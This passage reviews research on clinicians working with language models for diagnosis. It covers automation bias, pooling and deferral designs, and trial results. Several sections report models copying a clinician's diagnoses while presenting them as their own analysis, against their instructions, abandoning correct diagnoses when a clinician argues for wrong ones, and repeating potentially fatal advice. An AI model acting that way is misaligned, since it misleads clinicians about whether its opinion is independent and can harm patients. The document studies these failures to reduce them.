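Researchers also choose which cases contain planted errors. A model's own errors tend to occur in difficult cases, where fewer physicians have a correct answer that the model could lead them to abandon, but fewer can recognise that the model's answer is wrong.

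### Mistakes that nobody planted

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied the natural errors of an assistant built on GPT-4o. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients with conditions chosen for their difficulty. The assistant listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The physician could see the suggestions in a randomly chosen set of consultations. In the rest, the system recorded the suggestions but hid them.

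The visible suggestions helped overall. Physicians included the right disease among their three diagnoses in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. But when the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when the physician could see the suggestion and 38.8% when it was hidden.

Automation bias does not account for the whole 55.8%, because physicians made the same mistake as the assistant more than a third of the time when its suggestions were hidden. The other 17 points may be errors that physicians adopted from the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.09). Even the hidden suggestions were not fully independent of the physician, because the assistant worked only from the conversation. If a physician asked only about the heart, the assistant would have had little other information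 to use.

A trial in kidney medicine found far less harm. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, physicians wrote down their diagnoses, read a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Physicians corrected 85 of the 178 diagnoses that they had initially got wrong and GPT-5 had got right. They left the other 93 uncorrected, so the larger problem in this trial was too little trust in the model.

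The figure of one in 69 probably makes physicians look more resistant to wrong suggestions than they were. The 69 seem to be all of this group's initially correct answers, since the group gave roughly half of the trial's 556 answers and about a quarter of its answers were right before the suggestion. Many of the 69 would have been followed by a correct suggestion, which could not have misled the physician. Writing down a diagnosis first may also have made physicians less likely to change their answers, whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

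There is little evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot that patients used beforehand. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and they did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot. The notes could also have been similar because physicians ignored the chatbot or because it mostly agreed with them.

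Qazi's team has since tried to make physicians warier of bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six vignettes, three of which again had planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating supplied by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

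The traffic light may work less well on errors that a model makes on its own. Other models are unlikely to share a mistake that a researcher inserted, but models often make the same mistakes, so the traffic light could show green for a wrong diagnosis.

### Models that repeat the clinician's opinion

Clinicians also influence the model, which is harder for them to notice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had physicians diagnose vignettes with a customised GPT-4 in two workflows. In the AI-first workflow, the physician gave the model only the case. In the AI-second workflow, the physician recorded an opinion on the case and then gave the model both. Physicians' overall scores did not differ significantly between the two workflows, but the model's answers did.

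A facilitator noticed in the transcripts that the model's answers seemed to follow the physicians', so the researchers compared 29 cases from each workflow. They checked whether the model's list contained all three diagnoses that a clinician in the AI-second group had initially given for the same vignette. It did in 14 AI-second cases (48%) and one AI-first case (3%). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

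The model's instructions should have prevented this. The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) reports that the model was told to analyse the case independently "BEFORE making any consideration" of the physician's input. The researchers decided on this comparison only after the trial, and the sample is small, but the gap in diagnoses is much too large to be due to chance.

Several of the same researchers then tested newer models in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They call the effect content steering, meaning that a model adopts diagnoses or plans a clinician has given it and presents them as its own analysis. They distinguish this from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Content steering is harder for a clinician to notice than open agreement, because a copied diagnosis looks the same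 as an independent one.

The experiment used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each configuration answered each case 20 times in each of three conditions:

- with the case alone
- with an expert's opinion, which included the correct diagnosis and appropriate next steps
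- with a misleading opinion, which was the expert's list of diagnoses without the correct one, and next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest

The instructions again told the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. Two competent diagnosticians will agree on many diagnoses anyway, so Lopez and colleagues measured the change in agreement:

steering = share of the clinician's items in the model's answer after it receives the opinion − share in its answer to the case alone.

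Steering is the increase in the share of a clinician's diagnoses that a model lists after receiving them. If a model lists three of five diagnoses unprompted and four after receiving them, the overlap rises from 60% to 80%, so the steering is 20 percentage points. Steering toward the diagnoses in the expert's opinion ranged from 10.6 points in one configuration of Gemini 3 Pro to 48.5 points in Qwen3 without reasoning. In a typical configuration, the share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

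### Better and worse answers from the same habit

The expert's opinion made all 21 configurations more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 points. The misleading opinion made them less likely to include it, by an average of 5.4 points, but its effect varied widely. One configuration of Gemini 3 Pro was unaffected, while GPT-4o lost 29.8 points.

The larger gain does not show that models can tell good opinions from bad ones, because the expert's list contained the answer and a model could improve just by copying it. The misleading list left the answer out but did not steer the model toward any particular mistake. It probably did harm by taking up space, since the model was asked for three to seven diagnoses and each one it copied left less room for its own. Some models may also have seen these published cases in training, which would help them keep the right diagnosis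 and make the harm look smaller.

A clinician who argues for a diagnosis can have a much larger effect. In a second experiment, each model first chose a final diagnosis. A scripted clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if it was right. The table compares the results with those for the misleading opinion.

| Model | Points lost after a misleading opinion | Switched from wrong to right when the clinician argued for the right diagnosis | Switched from right to wrong when the clinician argued for a wrong one |
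|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 11.7 | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 3.9 | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 10.4 | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 1.7–4.4 | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |

When GPT-4o switches to a clinician's answer, that is almost no evidence that the answer is right, because it switches whether the clinician is right or wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning switched roughly four times as often after a correct argument as after a wrong one, so its agreement is better evidence. But it also failed to switch after nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments, so a clinician who had found the right answer would often have had to overrule it.

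Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis did not always make it more persuasive. GPT-5, run without reasoning, abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one and in 16.5% when the clinician just asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more often when the clinician gave no reasons (73.9%) than when the clinician gave them (42.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare statement as an authoritative judgement.

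### Harmful advice and three remedies

The misleading opinions also contained 246 next steps that could hurt the patient, for example by delaying a necessary treatment or adding an invasive procedure. Physicians rated the potential harm of each step on the World Health Organization's scale. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, GPT-5 with high reasoning 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning 11.1%. In an average run, however, Gemini 3 Pro gave barely more of the harmful advice with the misleading opinions than with the case alone, so the opinions don't seem to have caused most of its bad advice.

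The simplest remedy to apply is more reasoning, which usually only requires changing a setting. It greatly reduced the damage from a misleading opinion in GPT-5 and Qwen3, but did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 and Qwen3 also resisted correct arguments when they reasoned more.

Another remedy is to run each case many times and keep only the advice that appears in more than half of the answers. Averaged over all configurations, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps. The benefit over asking once would be smaller, because the 32.1% counts any step that appeared even once in 20 runs. Voting also can't remove advice that a model repeats in most runs, and GPT-4o and Llama still gave about three in ten of the potentially fatal steps.

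The third remedy takes almost no effort. The researchers added a statement to the clinician's opinion that began "I am not confident in my reasoning", and tested it on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without the statement, the misleading opinion cut the share of GPT-5's answers that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding it eliminated that drop, and all three models still benefited fully from an expert's opinion.

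This prompt and two similar ones also nearly stopped the models from consistently repeating mildly or moderately harmful advice. They were less reliable against potentially fatal advice. GPT-5 repeated between 37.0% and 51.9% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, depending on the prompt, compared with 40.7% without any prompt.

A clinician who settles on a diagnosis too early seldom volunteers that they are unsure. A hospital's software could automatically add a statement of uncertainty to every opinion sent to the model, since the statement did not reduce the benefit of good opinions. The hospital could also withhold the clinician's opinion from the model, although the patient's record often contains it already.

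### Patients who arrive with a diagnosis

Patients can also sway a model's answers. Zuo, Wan and Wang turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient (*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, 2026). In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest, but left nothing out. After three rounds of conversation, the model chose one of four answers.

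All six models were less accurate with the biased patient. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8% to 65.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 64.0% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing. The losses should be smaller in ordinary use of a current model, because these models are old and few real patients hold to one explanation so firmly.

Between 46.7% and 81.0% of the models' errors matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one-third expected if errors fell evenly on the three wrong answers. That baseline is too low, because they chose the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's belief, and that answer would attract more than a third of the errors anyway. But plausibility alone is unlikely to explain a figure as high as 81.0%.

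Instructions helped only a little. The best of the three instructions told models to consider all relevant medical aspects, and it raised accuracy with the biased patient by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling models to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions made four of the six worse.

Handing the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, worked much better for every model except GPT-4o. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the interviewer, accuracy with the biased patient rose from 25.0% to 63.7%. But o1-mini was right 85.1% of the time when it interviewed the same patient itself, and only 63.7–75.5% of the time when it worked from other models' conversations, so it could not fully make up for a poor interview. The same may be true of a model that reads a clinician's notes.

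A patient's belief can also lead the clinician and the model to make the same error, even if neither learns the other's opinion. If a patient tells both that the pain is only heartburn, both start from the same biased account. Hiding the clinician's diagnosis from the model would not prevent this.

### Whether clinicians lose their own skill

Automation bias affects the case in front of the clinician, whereas a loss of skill would remain even when the clinician worked without the model. Loss of skill would also make the errors of clinicians and models more alike, because clinicians who had stopped drawing up their own differential diagnoses would increasingly miss what the model missed and be less able to recognise its mistakes.

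The direct evidence of skill loss comes from clinicians' use of AI that reads images. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that skills have eroded among endoscopists who use AI during colonoscopies. A similar loss is plausible among clinicians who use language models, but this finding can't show how large it would be, because spotting a growth on a screen and weighing a patient's history against a list of diseases are different skills that may fade at different rates.

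For language models, there are so far mostly warnings. The concern that trainees will accept fluent answers too early comes from viewpoint articles and surveys, according to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students ranked diagnoses before and after getting access to a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. That result measures the chatbot's immediate help and doesn't show how the students would do on the next case without it.

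To find out whether clinicians lose skill by working with a model, researchers would have to test them without it before and after months of use, and compare them with colleagues who had not used it. Routine accuracy figures could easily fail to show the loss, because if the model is good, a hospital's diagnoses may keep improving while its clinicians become less able to catch the errors that remain.

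## Second-opinion designs and what trials of them found

A hospital that wants a second opinion from a language model has to decide whether the clinician or the model sees the other's answer, and when. The simplest design lets the clinician open a chatbot at any point. Other designs set the order in which the two answer, combine their separate answers with a formula, or have models check one another before a clinician reads their answers. In most of the trials, clinicians did better with a model than without one, but no better than the model alone.

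### Free access to a chatbot

In free-access designs, the clinician reads the case, decides whether to consult the model and chooses what to type. The model can catch a poor differential or a badly weighed finding, but only if the clinician supplies the facts and asks an open question. For example, a clinician who has already settled on reflux may ask only which antacid to prescribe.

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues tested this design by randomly assigning 50 physicians to diagnose vignettes with either their usual references alone or those references and GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. All the physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot, so a failure to use it does not explain the small gain.

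The model was tested under better conditions alone than when physicians used it. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, and they gave the model the whole vignette with every question on the form. The physicians had no training in writing prompts, and more than a third of those given GPT-4 had used a chatbot at most once. The 92% figure is also imprecise because it comes from three runs on six cases. The confidence interval for the model's lead over physicians with references ran from 2 to 30 points.

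Goh and colleagues suggested training physicians to write prompts. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a later trial with 58 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using language models. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies at least ten hours of training in using GPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. Physicians with access to the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time per case. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the assisted physicians.

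This trial can't show how much the training helped, because both groups received it. The physicians in Pakistan also had far more room to improve than the physicians in Goh's trial, who scored 74% without a model. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial, says that Pakistan has too few specialists and that its doctors have heavy patient loads.

People with little experience of a disease seem to gain the most. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with a model chose the correct diagnosis, while none of those without one did. Such students can't do much to check the model, because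 they would seldom know when it was wrong.

### Generalists with GPT-5.4

The largest of these trials with a recent model appears in the latest version of *First, do NOHARM*. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 US generalist physicians six cases each from the paper's benchmark. Each physician worked through two cases with references and internet search but no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial AI products for clinicians. Because each physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between them should mostly cancel out.

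The physicians wrote a plan for each case, and software compared it with the specialists' ratings of possible actions. The score, called F1, combines precision *P* (how much of the plan was appropriate) with recall *R* (how much of what the patient needed was in it):

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Errors are weighted by the harm they could do, with weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Omitting one action that could prevent severe harm therefore counts as much as omitting three that could prevent moderate harm.

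Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, though Wu and colleagues describe the gains as modest. Assisted physicians scored lower than the leading models did alone. Many physicians used the AI little. The chat logs cover 222 cases from 72 of the 101 physicians, with an average of 1.8 exchanges per case, and physicians who sent more messages did not write better plans. The gap in scores between those who used AI and those who didn't was larger than the gap in the randomized comparison, but some of it may reflect more skilled physicians or easier cases.

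GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that physicians then left out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone, so each had included needed actions that the other had missed.

Adding all of a model's advice to a physician's plan can raise the F1 score even when some of the advice is bad. In an invented example, suppose the physician's plan has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.64. Adding the model's advice lowers precision to 0.85 but raises recall to 0.70, so F1 rises to 0.77. Since most severe errors in NOHARM are omissions, a longer plan will usually gain more in recall than it loses in precision.

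That calculation makes teamwork look better than it would in a hospital. It compares the combined plans with GPT-5.4 as the physicians used it, in very short conversations. A model given the full case and a carefully written prompt might have matched the combined plans. The grading software also counts an action as omitted if a plan implies it without stating it, and some physicians may have left out follow-up advice because they thought it obvious. The ratings ignore cost, so an extra test that does the patient no harm may lose few or no points.

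The choice of tool may matter too. In the benchmark, four clinical products that search medical references before answering made fewer severe errors than general-purpose models. When the physicians could choose their own resources, only some of the AI tools they picked were associated with better plans.

### The model's opinion before or after the clinician's

In an AI-first workflow, the model can suggest a disease before the clinician has settled on another one. An AI-second workflow can catch premature closure after it has happened, and it records what the clinician thought without help.

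Everett and colleagues compared the two in a trial with 70 clinicians, 39 of them still in training, using the same six vignettes and scoring scheme as Goh. Their customised GPT-4 gave five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It then combined its opinion with the clinician's in a table that listed each diagnosis, who had proposed it, and the evidence for and against it. The AI-second group saw this table straight after the model's opinion, while for the AI-first group it was optional.

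| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The abstract gives the model's score as 90%, which appears to be its median of 89.5%. The model did not score significantly higher than the assisted clinicians, but its result is based on only 30 answers. Physicians in Goh's trial had gained just 2 points from a similar model on the same cases, so Everett and colleagues credit the structured workflow for the larger gains in their own trial. Their clinicians were also more used to chatbots, as only 8% had never used one, compared with 32% in Goh's trial according to Everett and colleagues.

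The 75% is the average of the AI-second group's own first answers, given before they saw the model's, and not the result of a separate control group. Some of the improvement to 82% could therefore come from taking a second look at the case. A group that reread the vignette and revised its answers without the model would have shown how much.

In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the clinician saw the model's opinion and fell in 12. The number of cases with full marks rose from 61 to 88, out of 146. The averages don't show the 12 cases in which the clinician's answer got worse.

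### Why AI-first scored no worse

AI-first scored 3 points higher than clinician-first (95% confidence interval, 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher), even though it gives up the clinician's independent opinion. The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points, so it can't establish which order is better overall, but its result makes a large disadvantage for AI-first unlikely.

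Part of the explanation is that the model's opinion was right more often in these cases than the clinicians' own first ideas, so anchoring on it tended to help. Anchoring lowered scores in the trial where Qazi's team planted errors in the advice.

AI-second also failed to provide two independent opinions, because the model often copied the clinician's. A clinician who had overlooked the right disease was then less likely to find it in the model's reply. Both workflows made one party's opinion depend on the other's, and in AI-second the dependent opinion was the model's, which was the stronger of the two.

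Writing down an answer may make people reluctant to change it. In 83 cases, the AI-second clinicians' scores for the diagnosis and next steps did not change, though many of those answers already had full marks. A third of the AI-second group never asked the model anything beyond the required input, compared with 11% of the AI-first group. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group on the diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This is only weak evidence that AI-first is better, because it was one of several comparisons and the interval comes close to zero.

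A hospital can prevent the model from copying clinicians by having them record their opinions and withholding these from the model, as Bentegeac and colleagues did in their kidney-medicine trial. This is the only one of these workflows in which both opinions were independent, and the only one that would let a hospital keep counting how often the clinician is right when the model is wrong, and vice versa. In an AI-first workflow, clinicians see the model's answer before giving their own, so nobody knows what they would have said alone.

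The form of the advice matters as well as its timing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which physicians assessed radiology cases with a model's advice in different formats. The model's standard answer raised their accuracy by 5.0 points and a differential diagnosis raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Physicians given a differential still have to decide which diagnosis to believe, even though listing alternatives is an obvious way to counter premature closure.

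### Pooling lists without discussion

Pooling removes that decision. Each physician and each model writes a ranked list without seeing the others', and a computer merges the lists. Nobody can anchor on anybody else's answer, and no one has to judge a disagreement. The preprint by Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues (2024), *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, sets out the rule behind the results on 2,133 cases. If diagnostician *j* has weight *w*ⱼ and puts a disease at rank *r*ⱼ, the disease's total score is

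*S* = Σ *w*ⱼ / *r*ⱼ,

summed over everyone who listed it. A first place earns the full weight, a second place half and a third place a third.

Suppose two physicians and a model assess a breathless patient who has a clot in the lungs. Each physician has a weight of 1, and the model has a weight of 1.2. One physician's first diagnosis is pneumonia, the other's is heart failure, and the model's is pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. All three list a clot second.

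| Disease | Physician A | Physician B | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lungs | 0.5 (second) | 0.5 (second) | 0.6 (second) | 1.6 |
| Heart failure | – | 1.0 (first) | 0.4 (third) | 1.4 |
| Pericarditis | – | – | 1.2 (first) | 1.2 |
| Pneumonia | 1.0 (first) | – | – | 1.0 |

The clot comes first in the merged list although nobody ranked it first. Pooling can therefore move a diagnosis to the top when everyone considered it but nobody favoured it. It can't add a diagnosis that is missing from every list, and it can rank a lone specialist's correct diagnosis below a wrong one that the others preferred.

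The weights come from past performance. Every person and model starts at 1, and the computer goes through a fifth of the cases one by one. When a diagnostician gets a case right, their weight rises by the share of the group that got it wrong, which rewards catching what others miss. In a group of three, a correct diagnosis adds two-thirds if both others are wrong, a third if one is wrong, and nothing if everyone is right. Many physicians had solved too few cases for a reliable weight of their own, so they all shared an average one.

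Zöller and colleagues found that combining one physician's diagnoses with one model's gave better results than either alone. This was true for all five models, even though most of them were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's results more than adding another physician did, and even the weakest model usually helped slightly. Giving each physician and model equal weight generally worked too, though usually not quite as well.

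The overlap in errors limits how much pooling can improve accuracy. Merging one physician's list with the best model's could raise the model's accuracy from 66% to at most 76%, because both lists missed the right disease in the remaining cases. With five physicians, the limit rises to 85%. The actual gains are smaller if merging pushes a correct but low-ranked disease out of the top five.

With only two diagnosticians, the rule also depends heavily on the weights. Without physician B in the example, pericarditis ranks first with 1.2, ahead of the clot with 1.1. When two lists have no disease in common, the top diagnosis of whoever has the higher weight always ranks first, whatever the patient's symptoms. The rule is much more useful with several physicians, but hospitals would have to pay for their time.

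Another practical problem with pooling is that the computer must recognise when two phrases mean the same disease. Exact matching to a medical vocabulary worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models', and software assigned the rest to the most similar term. No clinician treated a patient using a merged list, so the result shows how good the lists were, but not whether clinicians would follow them.

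A merged list of diagnoses can also be given back to a model. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which models ranked diagnoses in complex cases better when given the pooled answers of several clinicians. A model may copy a pooled list just as it copies a single opinion, but a group's list is less likely to omit the right disease.

### Models that check other models

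A hospital can also have models review each other's work before a clinician sees it. This takes no clinician time and can catch an error that one model makes and another doesn't. It doesn't help when a symptom is missing from the record, since all the models read the same text.

In NOHARM, Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements of leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model could revise its own plan, a second model could revise the first model's plan, or a final model could merge several plans written separately. Teams did not always beat the best single model, but they did when a strong model wrote the final plan. A poorly chosen order could make the advice worse.

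Reviewing a different model's plan raised the score by 2.6 points compared with self-review, after matching for final model and team size. This fits the idea that models from different companies make partly different errors. But the gain was small, and the choice of final model mattered more. A hospital with one excellent model and two mediocre ones should therefore use the excellent one last, and should not expect the panel to do much better than that model alone.

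Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, tested panels in which one model plays several medical specialists. Each specialist writes an opinion, and the panel then drafts and revises a joint report. The researchers ran eight models on 190 difficult published cases and scored the reports using another model, which they had calibrated against physicians' ratings. On average, the joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both.

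The average hides a decline in the quality of the best model's clinical conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked first of the eight, scored 1.88 on this criterion as the main specialist and 1.69 after the panel's discussion, although its safety score rose from 2.48 to 2.94 out of 3. Several weaker models reached better conclusions after the discussion. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, rose from 1.00 to 1.26. GPT-5.6 Sol's decline may be due to chance, because scores varied so much from case to case, but the panel clearly improved its report more than its conclusion.

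A panel of models may give better answers than a single model because it generates far more text, rather than because its members discuss the case. Bokov and colleagues point to research in which asking one model many times and combining its answers also improved results. They also cite a large benchmark of panel systems that found moderate gains in accuracy for more than ten times as much text. Any comparison of a panel with a single model should therefore give both the same amount of computing. Panels can also lose a correct answer as their members reach a consensus, just as a correct answer from only one physician can be lost when several physicians' answers are pooled.

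### Whether teams beat their better member

Across trials, clinicians assisted by a language model diagnosed more accurately on average than unassisted ones. Feuerriegel and co-authors, in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a small gain of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, this gain moves an average physician from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of unassisted physicians.

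Comparing physicians who use a model with physicians working alone doesn't show whether the physician added anything to the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed ten studies published by June 2025 and compared physicians using a model both with physicians alone and with the model alone. In the studies that tested the model alone, physicians using it did not consistently outperform it.

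Their pooled figures are weak evidence even for the gain over unassisted clinicians, because each combines only two or three studies. Assistance raised combined scores for diagnosis and management by 4.88 points (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12). But the prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new study's result, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. For diagnostic accuracy, the data were compatible with almost any effect. Assistance made no clear difference to the time clinicians took.

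The individual trials are more informative. The last column of the table shows what percentage of the gap between unassisted clinicians and the model closed when clinicians had assistance. A figure above 100% would mean that the assisted clinicians did better than the model.

| Trial | Clinicians alone | With the model | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, free access | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
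| Trained physicians in Pakistan, free access | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | about 71% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI-second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI-first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

None of the four reached 100%, and in NOHARM the assisted physicians also fell short of leading models. The shares are approximate because Goh's figures are medians and the others are averages. All of these trials used written cases, which favour the model, so the table does not show that a hospital would do better without physicians.

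Outside medicine, too, a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in many fields. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone in 85% of the studies. But on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, especially on tasks that involved making a decision.

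### When nobody knows which party is right

Complementary errors make it possible for a team to beat both its members, but only if someone can tell who is right when they disagree. In Amoei's invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician makes 95 errors and the model 75. They share 15, so there are 140 cases in which exactly one of them is right. If the team picks the right answer in a share *q* of those cases, its total is

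errors = 15 + 140 × (1 − *q*).

A team that always chose correctly would make only 15 errors. A team that always followed the model would be right in 80 of the 140 cases (*q* = 57%) and make 75 errors, the same as the model alone. A team that tossed a coin would make 85 errors, fewer than the clinician but more than the model. Most of the trials found this pattern, and an inability to tell good advice from bad is enough to produce it.

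To be more accurate than the model, then, a clinician has to settle disagreements with it correctly more often than the model is right in them. That threshold is not high in the example, at 57%, but it was 71% for the best of Zöller's models, and it rises with each improvement in the model.

In a study by Bentegeac and colleagues, physicians shown GPT-5's correct suggestions corrected 85 of 178 wrong diagnoses and kept 68 of their 69 correct ones. Even if GPT-5 had been wrong in all 69, which is very unlikely, always following it would have been right in 178 of 247 disagreements (72%), while the physicians would have been right in 153 (62%).

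*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested ConfiDx, a specially trained version of Llama 3.1, with medical experts on 200 cases. The experts' first diagnosis was wrong in 38 cases, and ConfiDx disagreed with 28 of those. It also disagreed with 14 of their 162 correct diagnoses. Two-thirds of its 42 disagreements were therefore over a real error, which is a good rate for a warning system.

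Yet the experts' accuracy hardly improved. ConfiDx alone was less accurate than the experts, so it must often have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. If the comparison is with their 81%, it gave the correct diagnosis in fewer than 14 of the 28 cases. In the other cases, an expert who reconsidered would have known that something might be wrong but would not have found the correct diagnosis in the model's reply.

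Better information about a model's reliability can help clinicians decide when to trust it, as the accuracy figures and traffic-light ratings did in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Everett and colleagues hope that future systems will report confidence that matches how often they are right. Such ratings have to distinguish the model's errors from its correct answers in cases where the clinician and model disagree, which are often the hard ones.

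A clinician who disagrees with the model can also order another test instead of choosing between the two diagnoses. If the clinician suspects pneumonia and the model suggests a clot in the lungs, a CT angiogram can often show which is right. In vignette trials, clinicians get credit for proposing such a scan but never see the result. These trials may therefore underestimate the value of a second opinion in a hospital, though the extra scans there would also cost money, cause delays and expose patients to radiation.

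## Deciding which cases a human should review

In most trials of second opinions, a clinician saw every answer the model gave. A busy hospital would seldom have the staff time for that, and a clinician who checks hundreds of mostly correct answers may stop checking carefully. Some designs therefore have clinicians review only selected cases, which works only if those cases include the model's errors.

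### A learned rule that picks the model or the clinician

In an early design for image reading, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a rule to decide whether to use a program's reading of an image or a clinician's (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2023). The program gives each image a score *s* for how likely disease is. The rule estimates the program's accuracy *a*(*s*) and the clinicians' accuracy *h*(*s*) from past images with similar scores. It uses the program's answer when *a*(*s*) > *h*(*s*) and leaves the other images to a clinician.

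Suppose (the figures are invented) that the program is right on 99% of mammograms with very low scores and radiologists on 97%, while for middling scores the program is right on 70% and radiologists on 85%. Under the rule, the program's answer would stand for the first group, and a radiologist would read the second. On archived British mammograms, Dvijotham's rule gave 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists with an arbiter, missed no more cancers and cut the radiologists' workload by 66%.

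Such a rule would be harder to build for a language model. It needs a confidence score that tracks accuracy, but Lange's group saw a model give the same confidence for an unfamiliar kind of patient as for a textbook case. It also needs many past cases that include the model's answer, the clinician's answer and a reference diagnosis, and a new version of the model could make the old scores meaningless. Even a perfect rule can only choose between the two answers, so it can't help when both are wrong.

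### Disagreement as a reason for review

Amoei and colleagues propose sending a case to an independent second clinician whenever the first clinician and the model disagree. An invented example shows which errors this finds. The first clinician and the model each decide whether each of six breathless patients has a clot in the lungs.

| Patient | Has a clot | Clinician | Model | Second clinician reviews |
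|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E | Yes | No | No | No |
| F | No | No | No | No |

The second clinician sees B, C and D, the three patients about whom exactly one party is wrong. Patient E, whose clot both missed, goes home. Shared errors on a yes-or-no question always escape review, because two wrong answers have to match. In open-ended diagnosis, Zöller and colleagues found that physicians and models usually name different diseases when both are wrong. Some shared errors would therefore reach the second clinician, who would have to think of a third diagnosis.

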